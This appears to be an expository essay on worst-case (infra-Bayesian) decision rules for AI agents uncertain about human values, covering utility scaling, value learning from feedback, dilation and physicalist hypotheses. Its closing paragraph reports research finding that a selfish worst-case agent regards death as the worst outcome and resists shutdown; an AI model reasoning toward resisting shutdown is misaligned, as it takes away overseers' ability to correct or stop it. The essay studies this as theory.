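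*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tried something similar with a simulated robot. A designer writes a reward function for a map of grass, dirt and a target, without considering lava. The robot treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants. It therefore considers plausible any reward function that would have produced similar behaviour on the original map, including some that penalise lava. It samples a set of these functions and picks the path with the best worst-case reward. On maps with lava, it entered the lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

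One version used a single worst-case reward function for the whole path, and another chose a new one at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since it guards against a designer whose wishes change from one square to the next. It still worked better, probably because the computation used sampled reward functions, and a single sample rarely contains the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

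### An example with two value hypotheses

Suppose the assistant can delete the near-duplicates (option A), sort everything into albums (B), move the near-duplicates into a compressed archive (C), or shut down and leave the folder alone. Under value function v1, the user wants to free up space, and under v2, the user wants everything kept and in order. Both functions give shutdown a value of 0.

| | v1 | v2 | Lowest value | v2 × 4 | Lowest value with v2 × 4 |
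|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 12 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| C: archive | 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| B: sort | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no probabilities for v1 and v2, the maximin rule picks B. Multiplying v2 by 4 changes none of the preferences it represents, including preferences between lotteries, but the rule then picks C.

Lotteries don't remove the problem. On the original scale, B already scores 3 under v2, the highest possible value, so no lottery has a better worst case. After the multiplication, an agent that chooses C with probability q and B otherwise gets 3 + 6q under v1 and 12 − 4q under v2. The two are equal at q = 0.9, so the best plan is 90% C and 10% B, with a worst case of 8.4. If the multiplier is 20, the best plan is about 51% C and 49% A. The agent then has almost an even chance of deleting pictures, although v2 ranks deletion below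 doing nothing.

As the multiplier grows without limit, the best plan approaches two-thirds A and one-third C, which is worth 11 under v1 and exactly 0 under v2. At that extreme, the agent maximizes v1 among the plans that do no worse than shutdown on average under v2.

### Why facts have no such problem

The maximin rule, as Kosoy described it to Filan, uses a fixed utility function. A dollar won on a red ball is worth as much as a dollar won on a black one, so a change of unit affects every column of the table equally. Multiplying only one column by 4 would imply that the prize is different.

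A probability distribution cannot be rescaled, because its probabilities must add up to 1. An a-measure can have a different total and an added constant, and multiplying v2 by 4 has the same effect on the minimum as giving its measure a total of 4. When the uncertainty is about facts, an agent that starts with a credal set can calculate the total and the constant from the evidence and the value of the excluded branch, but nothing comparable determines the unit of v2. Writing U(ω, v) = v(ω) therefore assumes that all the value hypotheses are already on a common scale.

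The traffic example shows how easy it is to make this choice unintentionally. Suppose an accident is as bad as somewhere between 100 and 1,000 minutes of waiting. One setting of the lights causes 230 minutes of waiting and 0.1 expected accidents a day, and another causes 280 minutes and no accidents. If the city measures harm in minutes, the worst cases are 330 and 280 minutes, so it picks the safer setting. If it measures harm in accidents, the worst cases are 2.4 and 2.8 accidents, so it picks the faster one. Both calculations use the same range, but the worst case is the highest exchange rate when harm is measured in minutes and the lowest when it is measured in accidents.

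### Choosing a zero

One common proposal is to give the status quo a value of 0 under every hypothesis. The example already does this, so the proposal can't settle the choice between B and C. But rescaling never changes a sign, so B and C are better than shutdown under both hypotheses whatever the units, and A is worse than shutdown under v2. An agent that uses this zero never picks a plan that is worse in expectation than doing nothing under any of its hypotheses.

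The protection depends on which outcome's value is set to zero. If A is worth 0 under both hypotheses instead, the lowest values are 0 for A, −3 for C, −9 for B and −12 for shutdown, so the agent chooses A and deletes the pictures. Likewise, it chooses B if B is set to zero, and C if C is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent always chooses the option set to zero unless some alternative is better under every hypothesis. Shutdown loses in the example only because B and C are both better than it under every hypothesis.

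They compared three reference points for their robot. With its starting position as the reference, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. With the average features of its training runs, it falls back on familiar behaviour. The third version compared each path with all the others available. The training baseline worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

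For a more capable agent, "the status quo" is also a prediction. The assistant has to estimate what will happen to the folder if it shuts down, and an error in that estimate shifts the zero point. Minimax regret avoids this problem because a shortfall is the difference in value between two options, so the zero point cancels. However, its choice still depends on the unit. In the example, it picks A if v2's multiplier is below 0.75, C if it is between 0.75 and 9, and B if it is higher.

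### Choosing a unit

The zero-one rule from economics rescales every utility function so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. Here v1 ranges over 12 points and v2 over 4, so the rule multiplies v2 by 3. Another method equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variances are 22.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 9, so this method also multiplies v2 by 3, the square root of 9. After rescaling, the lowest values are 6 for C and 3 for B, and the agent picks C.

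Suppose the assistant could also shuffle the photographs at random. Shuffling is worth 0 under v1, since it frees no space, and −9 under v2. Neither kind of user would ask for it, but adding it gives both functions a range of 12, so the zero-one rule leaves v2 on its original scale and the agent chooses B again. The equal-variance rule now multiplies v2 by only about 1.15, so the agent chooses B under that rule too.

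The most detailed defence of equal variance comes from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, who are mainly interested in people unsure which moral theory is right. They would respond to the shuffling option by normalising over all the options an agent might ever face, weighted by its original prior over them. Normalising separately within each decision can make an agent go round in circles, as in their example of three theories:

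| Probability of the theory | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, this kind of normalisation preserves only which one each theory prefers. If theories with a total probability of 0.7 prefer Y to X, 0.7 prefer Z to Y, and 0.6 prefer X to Z, the agent will choose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Normalising over all possible options avoids this circle, but it requires knowing roughly where today's options rank among everything the agent could ever do. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impractical. They accept this because they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to make one, but an agent's designer needs to know both.

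They prefer variance to range because they think equally probable theories should have an "equal say". Someone might give 1% probability to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. Giving both theories equal ranges makes a single lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so this person couldn't lie to a murderer to save their own family. Giving them equal variance reduces the ban's influence, because a theory that divides nearly all options into two groups has a large variance relative to its range.

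They also offer a geometric argument for giving every theory equal variance. If each option is an axis, a utility function is a point, and the functions that value all options equally form a diagonal line. A function on that line has no influence on the choice. A function's straight-line distance from the line is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. If distance is instead measured by the largest difference on any single axis, theories at equal distances have equal ranges.

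Equal variance has a drawback too, because unlike equal range, it changes when the same option is listed twice. Listing "sort into albums" a second time reduces v2's multiplier from 3 to about 2.7. Of the five methods compared in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, only equal range satisfied every axiom considered, although the post notes that duplicates matter less if the options have weights.

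A more serious problem for the maximin rule is that the "equal say" arguments depend on the agent averaging over hypotheses. If v1 and v2 are equally probable, an averaging agent picks A when v2's multiplier is below 1, C when it is between 1 and 6, and B, v2's favourite, when it is higher. A maximin agent limited to single options picks B when the multiplier is below 1.5 and C when it is higher, so raising v2's stakes moves it away from v2's favourite. This happens because a hypothesis affects the minimum only where it gives the lowest score, and scaling up its positive scores makes that less likely. There is therefore no reason to expect equal variance to be fair under maximin, even though it may be fair under averaging.

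Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on several reward functions. GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, using their mean and standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one of several reward functions can change how GRPO ranks answers. Its method removes the effect of scale by keeping the training signal's correlation with each reward function constant. For a single reward function, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing a zero by using a method that is unaffected by adding a constant to the rewards. These methods make training less sensitive to arbitrary choices of scale or zero, but they don't determine how much one goal should matter compared with another.

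Two reference outcomes would fix the unit as well as the zero, as freezing and boiling water do for a thermometer, but the hypotheses may disagree about how good those outcomes are. MacAskill and colleagues consider total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values the mean. If the two theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, the total view dominates almost every real decision because real populations are so much larger, whereas the average view dominates if they are scaled to agree about worlds with 10^100 people.

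Money is another common scale. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that is equally good. Suppose a client values money in proportion to either the amount or its square root. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth a guaranteed $50 in the first case and $25 in the second, and multiplying either utility function by 4 doesn't change this. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes a rule that picks the gamble with the highest worst-case certainty equivalent. This works well for investors, who want more money under every hypothesis. For the photographs, it would require asking how much each kind of user would pay, and a rich user who cares slightly might pay more than a poor one who cares a great deal.

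None of these methods finds a correct unit. A designer can still use one, as long as everyone understands that the choice is partly a value judgement. The safest conclusions are those that hold on every scale, for example that B and C are better than shutdown.

### Can the list of values leave out the truth?

Infra-Bayesianism was originally developed to handle non-realizability, and human values clearly pose the same problem in one respect. People's values depend on their minds, which are part of a world too complicated for the agent to model exactly, and any list of possible values a designer writes down will be short and crude by comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their robot will do badly unless its prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and every reward function had to be a weighted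 sum of these, probably none would be close to the true one.

Suppose the user in the example edits photographs professionally and needs every original at full quality, so that compressing any of them is worth −20. With v2 multiplied by 3 or 4, the maximin agent compresses the near-duplicates. Its guarantee covers only v1 and v2, so it doesn't apply to this user.

Infra-Bayesianism handles uncertainty about facts with hypotheses that leave some things open. A hypothesis about values could also be partial, for example by requiring only that keeping a picture is better than losing it. But leaving a fact open has a limited effect, because no outcome can have a probability above 1 and the agent knows how bad each outcome is. If a hypothesis doesn't limit how bad compression could be, option C has no lowest value. Somebody has to set a floor, and a floor of −1 leads to different choices from a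 floor of −100. Partial hypotheses about values therefore need a common scale even more than complete ones do.

The opposite view is that there may be no true utility function for the list to leave out. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for this using results from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different people. One theorem, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find compelling:

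1. Begin with a population in which everyone is equally and extremely happy. Making them all slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. If there are enough newcomers, sharing wellbeing equally at a level just above theirs is at least as good as the unequal outcome.
3. Making everyone in the resulting population slightly happier is an improvement.
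4. Everyone's life is still barely worth living, and the original population is at least as good as any population like that.

The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it isn't. A utility function gives each outcome one number, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people's judgements doesn't help, because a series of their pairwise choices will contain the same conflict.

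Eckersley instead proposes leaving some comparisons undecided, and proves that at least two steps in such a circle must be undecided. If only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. A set of utility functions can represent such an incomplete ranking. In the example, v1 and v2 both rank B and C above shutdown but rank every other pair differently. If the user's ranking is incomplete in this way, the set describes everything the user's values determine, and no hidden fact would narrow it down.

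The theorem doesn't prove that such a ranking is correct. Some philosophers give up one of the principles, and Eckersley objects that it would be irresponsible to build a particular choice into AI systems while people disagree so much. The theorem also has little bearing on photographs, since a user can have quite definite wishes about a folder and none about the ideal size of the human population.

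If a true utility function exists and is in the set, the maximin rule guarantees the plan a minimum score under that function. If it exists but isn't in the set, there is no guarantee. If no true utility function exists, the rule guarantees only a minimum score under every acceptable way of completing the user's values. This is still useful, but it makes planning for the worst case harder to defend, since v1 and v2 would both be partly right and neither could turn out to be the true utility function.

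### A disagreement about value learning

Someone learning the theory asked on the forum LessWrong whether it applies to value learning, in which an AI system has to work out what people want. They proposed the construction above, which treats people's unknown and possibly uncomputable utility function as part of the environment and takes the worst case over the possibilities that remain plausible.

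The respondent was sceptical, though they accepted that infra-Bayesianism shows how much is possible when the truth isn't among the hypotheses. They preferred a form of reasoning that didn't rely on extremes and made more sense to people. Their main objection was that the same utility function leads to different policies under different decision rules. If we start with a policy we know is good and look for a utility function that would make a worst-case agent follow it, that function may look strange to the people whose values it is meant to describe.

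In the running example, suppose the user would endorse C, and that multiplying v2 by 1.2 correctly describes how much each possible wish matters. An agent that assigns equal probability to v1 and v2 picks C, which it values at 5.7, compared with 5.4 for A and 3.3 for B. A maximin agent with the same numbers picks B, whose lowest value is 3, compared with 2.4 for C. The designer could make it pick C only by raising the multiplier above 1.5. The multiplier would then no longer describe how much each wish matters, so the user couldn't usefully check it by reflecting on what they care about. The respondent considered this kind of human reflection an important part of value learning.

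The questioner answered that a successful value learner should match people's preferences between lotteries as well as between outcomes. This would determine its utility function except for the zero and the unit, so the function ought to make sense to people. The respondent asked whether that was a hope or a guarantee. It can't be a guarantee for a maximin agent, because with v2 multiplied by 4, the agent prefers a lottery of 90% C and 10% B to either option. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, so no such function reproduces the maximin agent's choices.

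This objection applies only while the agent is unsure between v1 and v2. Once only one value hypothesis remains and the agent knows the relevant probabilities, the maximin rule maximises expected utility and the function means what people would expect. The questioner also conceded that people are less pessimistic than the theory's imaginary adversary, because they expect some good luck as well as bad.

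Dearnaley's *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* develops a milder pessimism that covers models of both the world and what people want. Acting on a mistaken model is like adding noise to a plan, and noise usually pushes things towards disorder rather than the worst possible outcome. Someone who guesses every answer on a five-choice test scores about 20%, whereas scoring 0% requires knowing the answers and avoiding them. Dearnaley would therefore set the zero at the most disordered state and assume that errors pull the result towards it. In a city this is almost as pessimistic as the maximin rule. In a minefield it implies the opposite, since random explosions would clear some of the mines.

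Dearnaley's proposal makes the agent less pessimistic about the effects of its own ignorance, but it still fixes only the zero point of the value functions, not their relative scale. If v1 and v2 both assign 0 to a destroyed folder, multiplying v2 by 4 leaves that value at 0 and multiplies all its other values by 4.

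## Whether a worst-case agent learns what people value

An agent that plans for the worst may see no reason to reduce its uncertainty about values by asking people. The person who proposed treating values as part of the environment also raised this worry. If the imaginary adversary always picks the worst possibility that remains, learning more might only remove good possibilities and leave the worst one in place. Whether that happens depends on when the agent takes the minimum and on which value hypotheses are in its set.

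### A tip that is right three times in four

Suppose an assistant has to book a holiday for a user who loves either the sea or the mountains. The assistant has no probabilities for the two. A lake would be an acceptable compromise. Before booking, the assistant gets a tip from the user's friend, who names the right destination with probability 0.75, whether it is the sea or the mountains.

| | User loves the sea | User loves the mountains | Lowest value |
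|---|---|---|---|
| Book the sea | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Book the mountains | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Book the lake | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the tip | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The adversary can choose the user's tastes but can't make the friend wrong more than a quarter of the time. An assistant that plans ahead therefore follows the friend's tip and would give up as much as 0.75 to get it. With three friends who make mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the guarantee rises to 4.22.

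Suppose the assistant waits for the tip, hears "sea", and conditions each hypothesis separately. Both hypotheses remain possible, so booking the sea is still worth either 5 or 0, and the assistant books the lake. It would do the same after a hundred tips of "sea", because all hundred could be wrong, though that is very unlikely. The worry is justified for this agent, which would give up nothing to get advice.

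An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update keeps to the plan, because the update retains the probability each hypothesis gave the tip and the value of the excluded branch. After "sea", the hypothesis that the user loves the sea has a measure of 0.75. Its constant is 0, since the plan would have sent a sea lover to the mountains after the other tip. The hypothesis that the user loves the mountains has a measure of 0.25 and a constant of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

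| After the tip "sea" | User loves the sea | User loves the mountains | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the sea | 3.75 + 0 = 3.75 | 0 + 3.75 = 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Book the lake | 2.25 + 0 = 2.25 | 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.50 | 2.25 |

These constants apply if the assistant would also have followed the other tip. If it would instead have booked the lake after "mountains", the constants are 0.75 and 2.25. Booking the sea then scores 2.25 and booking the lake scores 3, so the assistant sticks to the lake. With this update, an agent keeps to a good plan, but it has to find that plan by comparing whole policies at the start.

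An agent that does this learns much as a Bayesian would. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when the bookie must choose before the evidence appears, the agent's best plan is also best for a Bayesian with the least favourable prior. Here, any prior that gives the sea a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 is least favourable. A Bayesian who started at 1/2 would be 75% sure of the sea after the tip and would book it. If the bookie could choose after hearing the tip, the tip would not help the agent. People's tastes in holidays are usually settled before their friends are asked about them, so the game in which the bookie chooses first seems the better model. That model would fit less well if the user's wishes changed in response to the tip.

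### When looking cannot raise the minimum

Planning ahead isn't always enough. If x is an option and v a value hypothesis, an agent that will learn v before choosing can guarantee

min over v of (max over x of v(x)),

and one that will learn nothing can guarantee

max over x of (min over v of v(x)).

Feedback can raise the guarantee only if the first number is larger. For the holiday, the numbers are 5 and 3.

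The guarantees with and without information can also be equal. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three paths. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. In the paper's example, the agent can never see where the last path leads. Suppose instead that looking is possible but reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and that the gold is worth 1, the chest 2 and a snake −1. If the last path leads to a snake, the best option is the gold, so even perfect information guarantees only 1. The agent can get that by taking the gold immediately, and looking first would reduce the guarantee to 0.9. A maximin agent therefore never looks, even though it plans ahead and updates correctly.

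Looking would instead be the best choice for an agent with an ordinary prior over the two possibilities, if that prior gave the chest a probability between 10% and 95%. Looking also minimises the maximum regret, because its regret is at most 0.1, while taking the gold straight away could lead to a regret of 1.

Kazemipour and colleagues had to solve this problem for agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden, for example because a human supervisor is away. Their algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has never observed one. The maximin rule supports this if the reward can never be seen, but the assumption also deters the agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to see. They therefore alternate it with a second process that seeks out unobserved rewards. They proved that the combination gets close to the best worst-case policy in a polynomial number of steps,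 and it outperformed an earlier method on four dozen benchmarks. The agent can be pessimistic and still learn here only because the designers added exploration separately. They also assumed that rewards lie in a known range and that the supervisor never misreports them, which are strong assumptions about human values.

### Evidence the agent already has

The guarantee of 3.75 is an average over both possible tips. If the friend says "sea" and the user loves the mountains, the user gets 0, and it doesn't help them that the plan would have worked after the other tip. A designer might instead want a guarantee that holds given everything people already know about the actual world. One way to get it is to give the agent all that knowledge before it takes the minimum.

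The drawback is that the agent can't learn about values from anything it was given at the start. If the starting information includes the tip "sea", following the tip is the same as booking the sea, which is worth 5 or 0, so the assistant books the lake. Later evidence can become useless too. If the starting information is detailed enough for the assistant to predict what a second friend will say, that friend's answer has the same probability under both hypotheses and can't help distinguish them.

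Giving a maximin agent more information at the start makes its guarantee more relevant to the actual world but leaves it less to learn from. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't face this trade-off, because it reaches the same beliefs whether evidence arrives before or after it starts planning. Designers of a maximin agent could instead use what they know to drop value hypotheses that explain it badly, but they would then need to choose a cutoff.

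### Answers that widen the set

Conditioning can even make an agent less certain no matter what it observes. In the earlier example from Grünwald and Halpern, where a signal could be related to a variable in any way, a probability of 2/3 widened to the whole range from 0 to 1 whichever signal appeared. Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

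Suppose the assistant knows that 70% of similar users love the sea, so booking the sea is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. It asks the user, who replies either "same as last year" or "somewhere different", but it doesn't know where the user went last year or how the reply relates to what they love. After either reply, the probability that the user loves the sea could be anything from 0 to 1. If the assistant conditions every distribution in its set on the reply, it books the lake, which is worth only 3, so it would give up as much as 0.5 in expected value to avoid hearing the reply.

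An infra-Bayesian agent plans to ignore the reply and keeps to that plan. After hearing "same as last year", it still values the sea at 3.5. Its lower expectation for switching to the lake is 2.1, because in the worst case every sea lover gives this reply and nobody else does. Free information never lowers the guarantee of an agent that plans ahead, since it can plan to ignore the information.

But this agent hasn't learned anything from the reply either. Dilation occurs only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the reply and the user's tastes. Evidence that the two are independent would prevent dilation, but it would also make the reply useless. The assistant needs a lower limit on how reliably people's answers reflect their tastes, as it had for the friend.

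### Behaviour that fits opposite values

Suppose the friend is either helpful, and right 75% of the time, or contrary, and wrong 75% of the time, and the assistant doesn't know which. A sea lover's helpful friend and a mountain lover's contrary friend both say "sea" 75% of the time. The assistant can't tell these cases apart, however many tips it gets, so it can guarantee only the lake's value of 3.

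Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer can't help. Any reward function fits this behaviour if combined with a suitable planner. For example, someone who competently pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −R, but consistently acts against it.

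An agent that can't tell R from −R is in the same position as the agent that didn't know which move led to Heaven and which to Hell. Whatever it does, it loses at least half the gap between the best and worst possible results under one of the two functions. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal under some reward function that the agent can't rule out. Learning values from behaviour is hopeless in this sense without assumptions about the planner. If a maximin agent's set contains both a utility function and its negative, and shutdown is worth 0, no option has a worst-case value above 0, so the assistant with the photographs could do no better than shut down.

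The agent can't identify a person's values just by preferring simpler explanations of their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than any realistic one, such as that the person cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that at every moment they want only to do exactly what they are doing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which observation alone can't provide.

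Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that someone's behaviour can be enough to infer what they value. The proposal weighs how well the behaviour maximises a utility function against how complicated that function is. A function that rewards whatever the person does is typically about as complicated as the behaviour, so it scores poorly. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain sense. The conjecture is false as stated, though Kosoy notes that other versions might be true. Kosoy also expects the inference to become exact only as agents approach the ideal, and people are far from it.

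This approach excludes the self-defeating person because it gives behaviour credit for maximising a function but not for minimising it. That seems reasonable, but it is the kind of assumption about planners that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a general assumption is enough to infer what people value without a detailed account of human biases.

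Even when people sensibly pursue what they want, their choices may not reveal what that is. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers users who learn from experience but misperceive some of it. Suppose two options succeed 90% and 30% of the time, and a user perceives 20% of successes and 80% of failures as successes. The options then seem to succeed 26% and 62% of the time. The paper proves that this user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates. An AI system that sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether the user has settled on the better option or the worse one.

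Intervening can help if the user has confirmation bias and so discounts unexpected failures. The system makes the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually abandons it, but a biased user who was confident enough initially probably won't. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of failures. The system learns nothing from this test about users whose only bias is to overlook a fixed share of successes, because they notice forced failures as well as anyone. The test also deliberately gives users bad results, a harm that a cautious agent would have to take into account.

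### What feedback has to reveal

Developers often learn a reward function from people's comparisons of two results. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, model the probability that person k prefers result i to result j as

1 / (1 + exp(−α_k (R(i) − R(j)))),

where α_k measures how far to trust that person. If α_k is known to be 1, a 73% preference means that the rewards differ by about 1. If it is unknown, a difference of 2 with α_k = 0.5 fits equally well, and so does a difference of −1 with α_k = −1. The comparisons say nothing about the zero point, because only differences enter the formula.

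Each gap needs its own remedy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that knowing the reward of one reference action can make the reward function unique, in a model that already fixes the unit. If the noise in people's judgements is unknown, the unit is unknown too, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two absolute thresholds are enough to determine both the reward function and its unit. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of being judged better than 0 and a 50% chance of being judged better than 1, its average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. But this gives different value hypotheses a common scale only if the thresholds mean the same thing under all of them. To settle the sign, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable people outnumber contrary ones, which is another normative assumption, although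 a fairly mild one. Under this assumption, their method found the right sign in about 99% of simulated cases.

Watching someone act over time leaves a different ambiguity about their reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour, however much of it is observed, can't distinguish a reward function from one that also adds reward for moving to certain states and subtracts the same amount, suitably discounted, for leaving them. These additions and subtractions cancel out as long as actions have the same effects, but they may not cancel in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still predict wrongly when circumstances change, though some predictions hold for every reward function that fits.

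An agent doesn't need to know the exact reward function if the remaining candidates recommend similar actions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect every reward function that fits the feedback and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. They call that loss the feedback's "uninformativeness" for the decision. In the holiday example without a tip, the uninformativeness is 2 if the loss is regret, because the lake falls 2 short of the best destination under both hypotheses. If both kinds of user liked the sea best, it would be 0 even though their other tastes were unknown.

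For repeated decisions, the theory of partial monitoring describes how fast regret can grow when a learner sees feedback but not its own reward. Suppose the assistant books a trip every month. If the user's reactions to good bookings are enough to compare the destinations, the assistant can keep its regret after T trips to about √T. If it can compare them only by doing something worse, such as making the user fill in a long questionnaire, regret grows like T^(2/3). If nothing it can do reveals the difference, regret grows in proportion to T, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classes the game as hopeless. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same three rates when an adversary chooses the losses. Kosoy has proposed extending this theory to agents whose actions change the state of the world. Ruling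 out traps isn't enough to make learning possible for such agents, because they may still never find out which results were good.

In the infra-Bayesian setting, the adversary may also control how reliable the feedback is. Suppose the chance that the friend says "sea" can vary from trip to trip, between 55% and 95% for a sea lover and between 5% and 45% for a mountain lover. These ranges don't overlap, so the assistant can learn the user's tastes from the long-run frequency of "sea", whatever the adversary does. If the ranges are 40–90% and 10–60%, the adversary can keep the chance at 50% for both kinds of user, and the tips then carry no information about the user's tastes. Any booking's value to a sea lover plus its value to a mountain lover is at most 6, whereas an assistant that knew the user's tastes would get 5 with either kind of user. An assistant that can't learn them must therefore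 have an average regret of at least 2 a trip with at least one kind of user.

Regret about values can stop accumulating in a repeated problem like this one only if the agent can tell apart any two value hypotheses that no single policy can satisfy. To do this, the agent needs an action that it can take without unacceptable loss and for which the two hypotheses allow no feedback distribution in common.

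## How the infra-Bayesian programme itself handles human values

In Kosoy's plan for an AI that learns what someone values, the AI works out who its user is under each hypothesis about the universe and infers one utility function for that person. It then averages across hypotheses using an ordinary prior, rather than using a credal set of utility functions. Knightian uncertainty enters only through the hypotheses, which can leave facts about physics and computation open. The plan is still informal, and it depends on first deciding what a utility function should be a function of.

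### Caring about things nobody observes

In most of reinforcement learning theory, utility depends on what the agent observes. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. But people also care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this mismatch the value ontology problem, where an ontology is the set of things a utility function can refer to.

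An obvious repair is to give each observation o the average utility of the situations in which it could occur:

u(o) = E[U(ω) | o],

where ω is the full state of the world and U is what the person really cares about. Suppose the assistant copies the photographs to a drive that it can't inspect, and the user wants the copy to be readable. If 90% of drives that report success hold a readable copy, the message "backup complete" is worth 0.9. An assistant that always gets this message does well according to u. But the user has only one drive, and the copy on it is worth either 1 or 0. Learning theory aims for guarantees that hold in each possible universe, whereas u averages over universes.

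The repair also makes it hard to define what it means for an AI to share a person's values. The AI's utility function would refer to the AI's observations and the person's to the person's own observations, so the two functions would not be about the same things.

Kosoy has proposed two solutions. The first keeps the usual division between agent and environment but defines rewards on hidden states. A fixed list of hidden states can rule out some observations in advance, but those observations may still occur, because the list comes from the agent's values and not from how the world works. Kosoy therefore looks for ontologies that allow any observation and still let the agent learn to do well, and has since described a way to construct many of them.

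### Values that refer to computations

The second solution, from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), changes what a hypothesis describes. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism. An ordinary hypothesis predicts the agent's observations, whereas a physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, in whatever terms physics uses. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent then searches that universe for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

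An agent's values have to refer to something that stays the same when its theory of physics changes. An agent that wants paperclips might do best to model the world as quantum fields, but no paperclips appear in the equations. A designer could add a rule for translating fields into paperclips, but this would make some absurd hypotheses look simple. For example, "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles" is short when stated in terms of paperclips, even though it is a very complicated claim about fields. Kosoy and Appel instead attach value to the computations that physical processes carry out. For a person, the relevant computation might be the one their brain performs.

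To determine which computations a universe runs, the theory considers every way that the results of programs could turn out, including impossible ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If someone has worked out the product on a calculator, only 63 is consistent with the universe's history, so the universe has run that computation. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, 16 and 42 are also consistent with its history, and the universe hasn't run the computation. Every physicalist agent's utility depends on the results of programs and on which programs the universe runs, so two such agents share the same values if they have the same utility function.

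The test works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the results of programs. An agent with a single probability distribution over the results would find that more or less every program is always running.

### The monotonicity principle

The original theory's test could show that a program was running but could never rule one out, because a closer look at the universe might reveal it. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore always had to allow for the possibility that more programs were running, which had a strange consequence for values. Suppose only two programs matter, a happy life and a miserable one.

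| Programs known to be running | Utility if no others run | Lowest utility if others might run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Happy life | 10 | 0 |
| Miserable life | −10 | −10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent acts on the last column. It has a reason to create a happy life but none to prevent a miserable one, because it must always assume the miserable life might be running anyway. Kosoy and Appel proved that such an agent, whatever utility function it starts with, acts as though running more programs could never make things worse. They call this the monotonicity principle.

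The monotonicity principle implies that no world is worse than an empty one. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst outcome, and creating another copy of the agent never does harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

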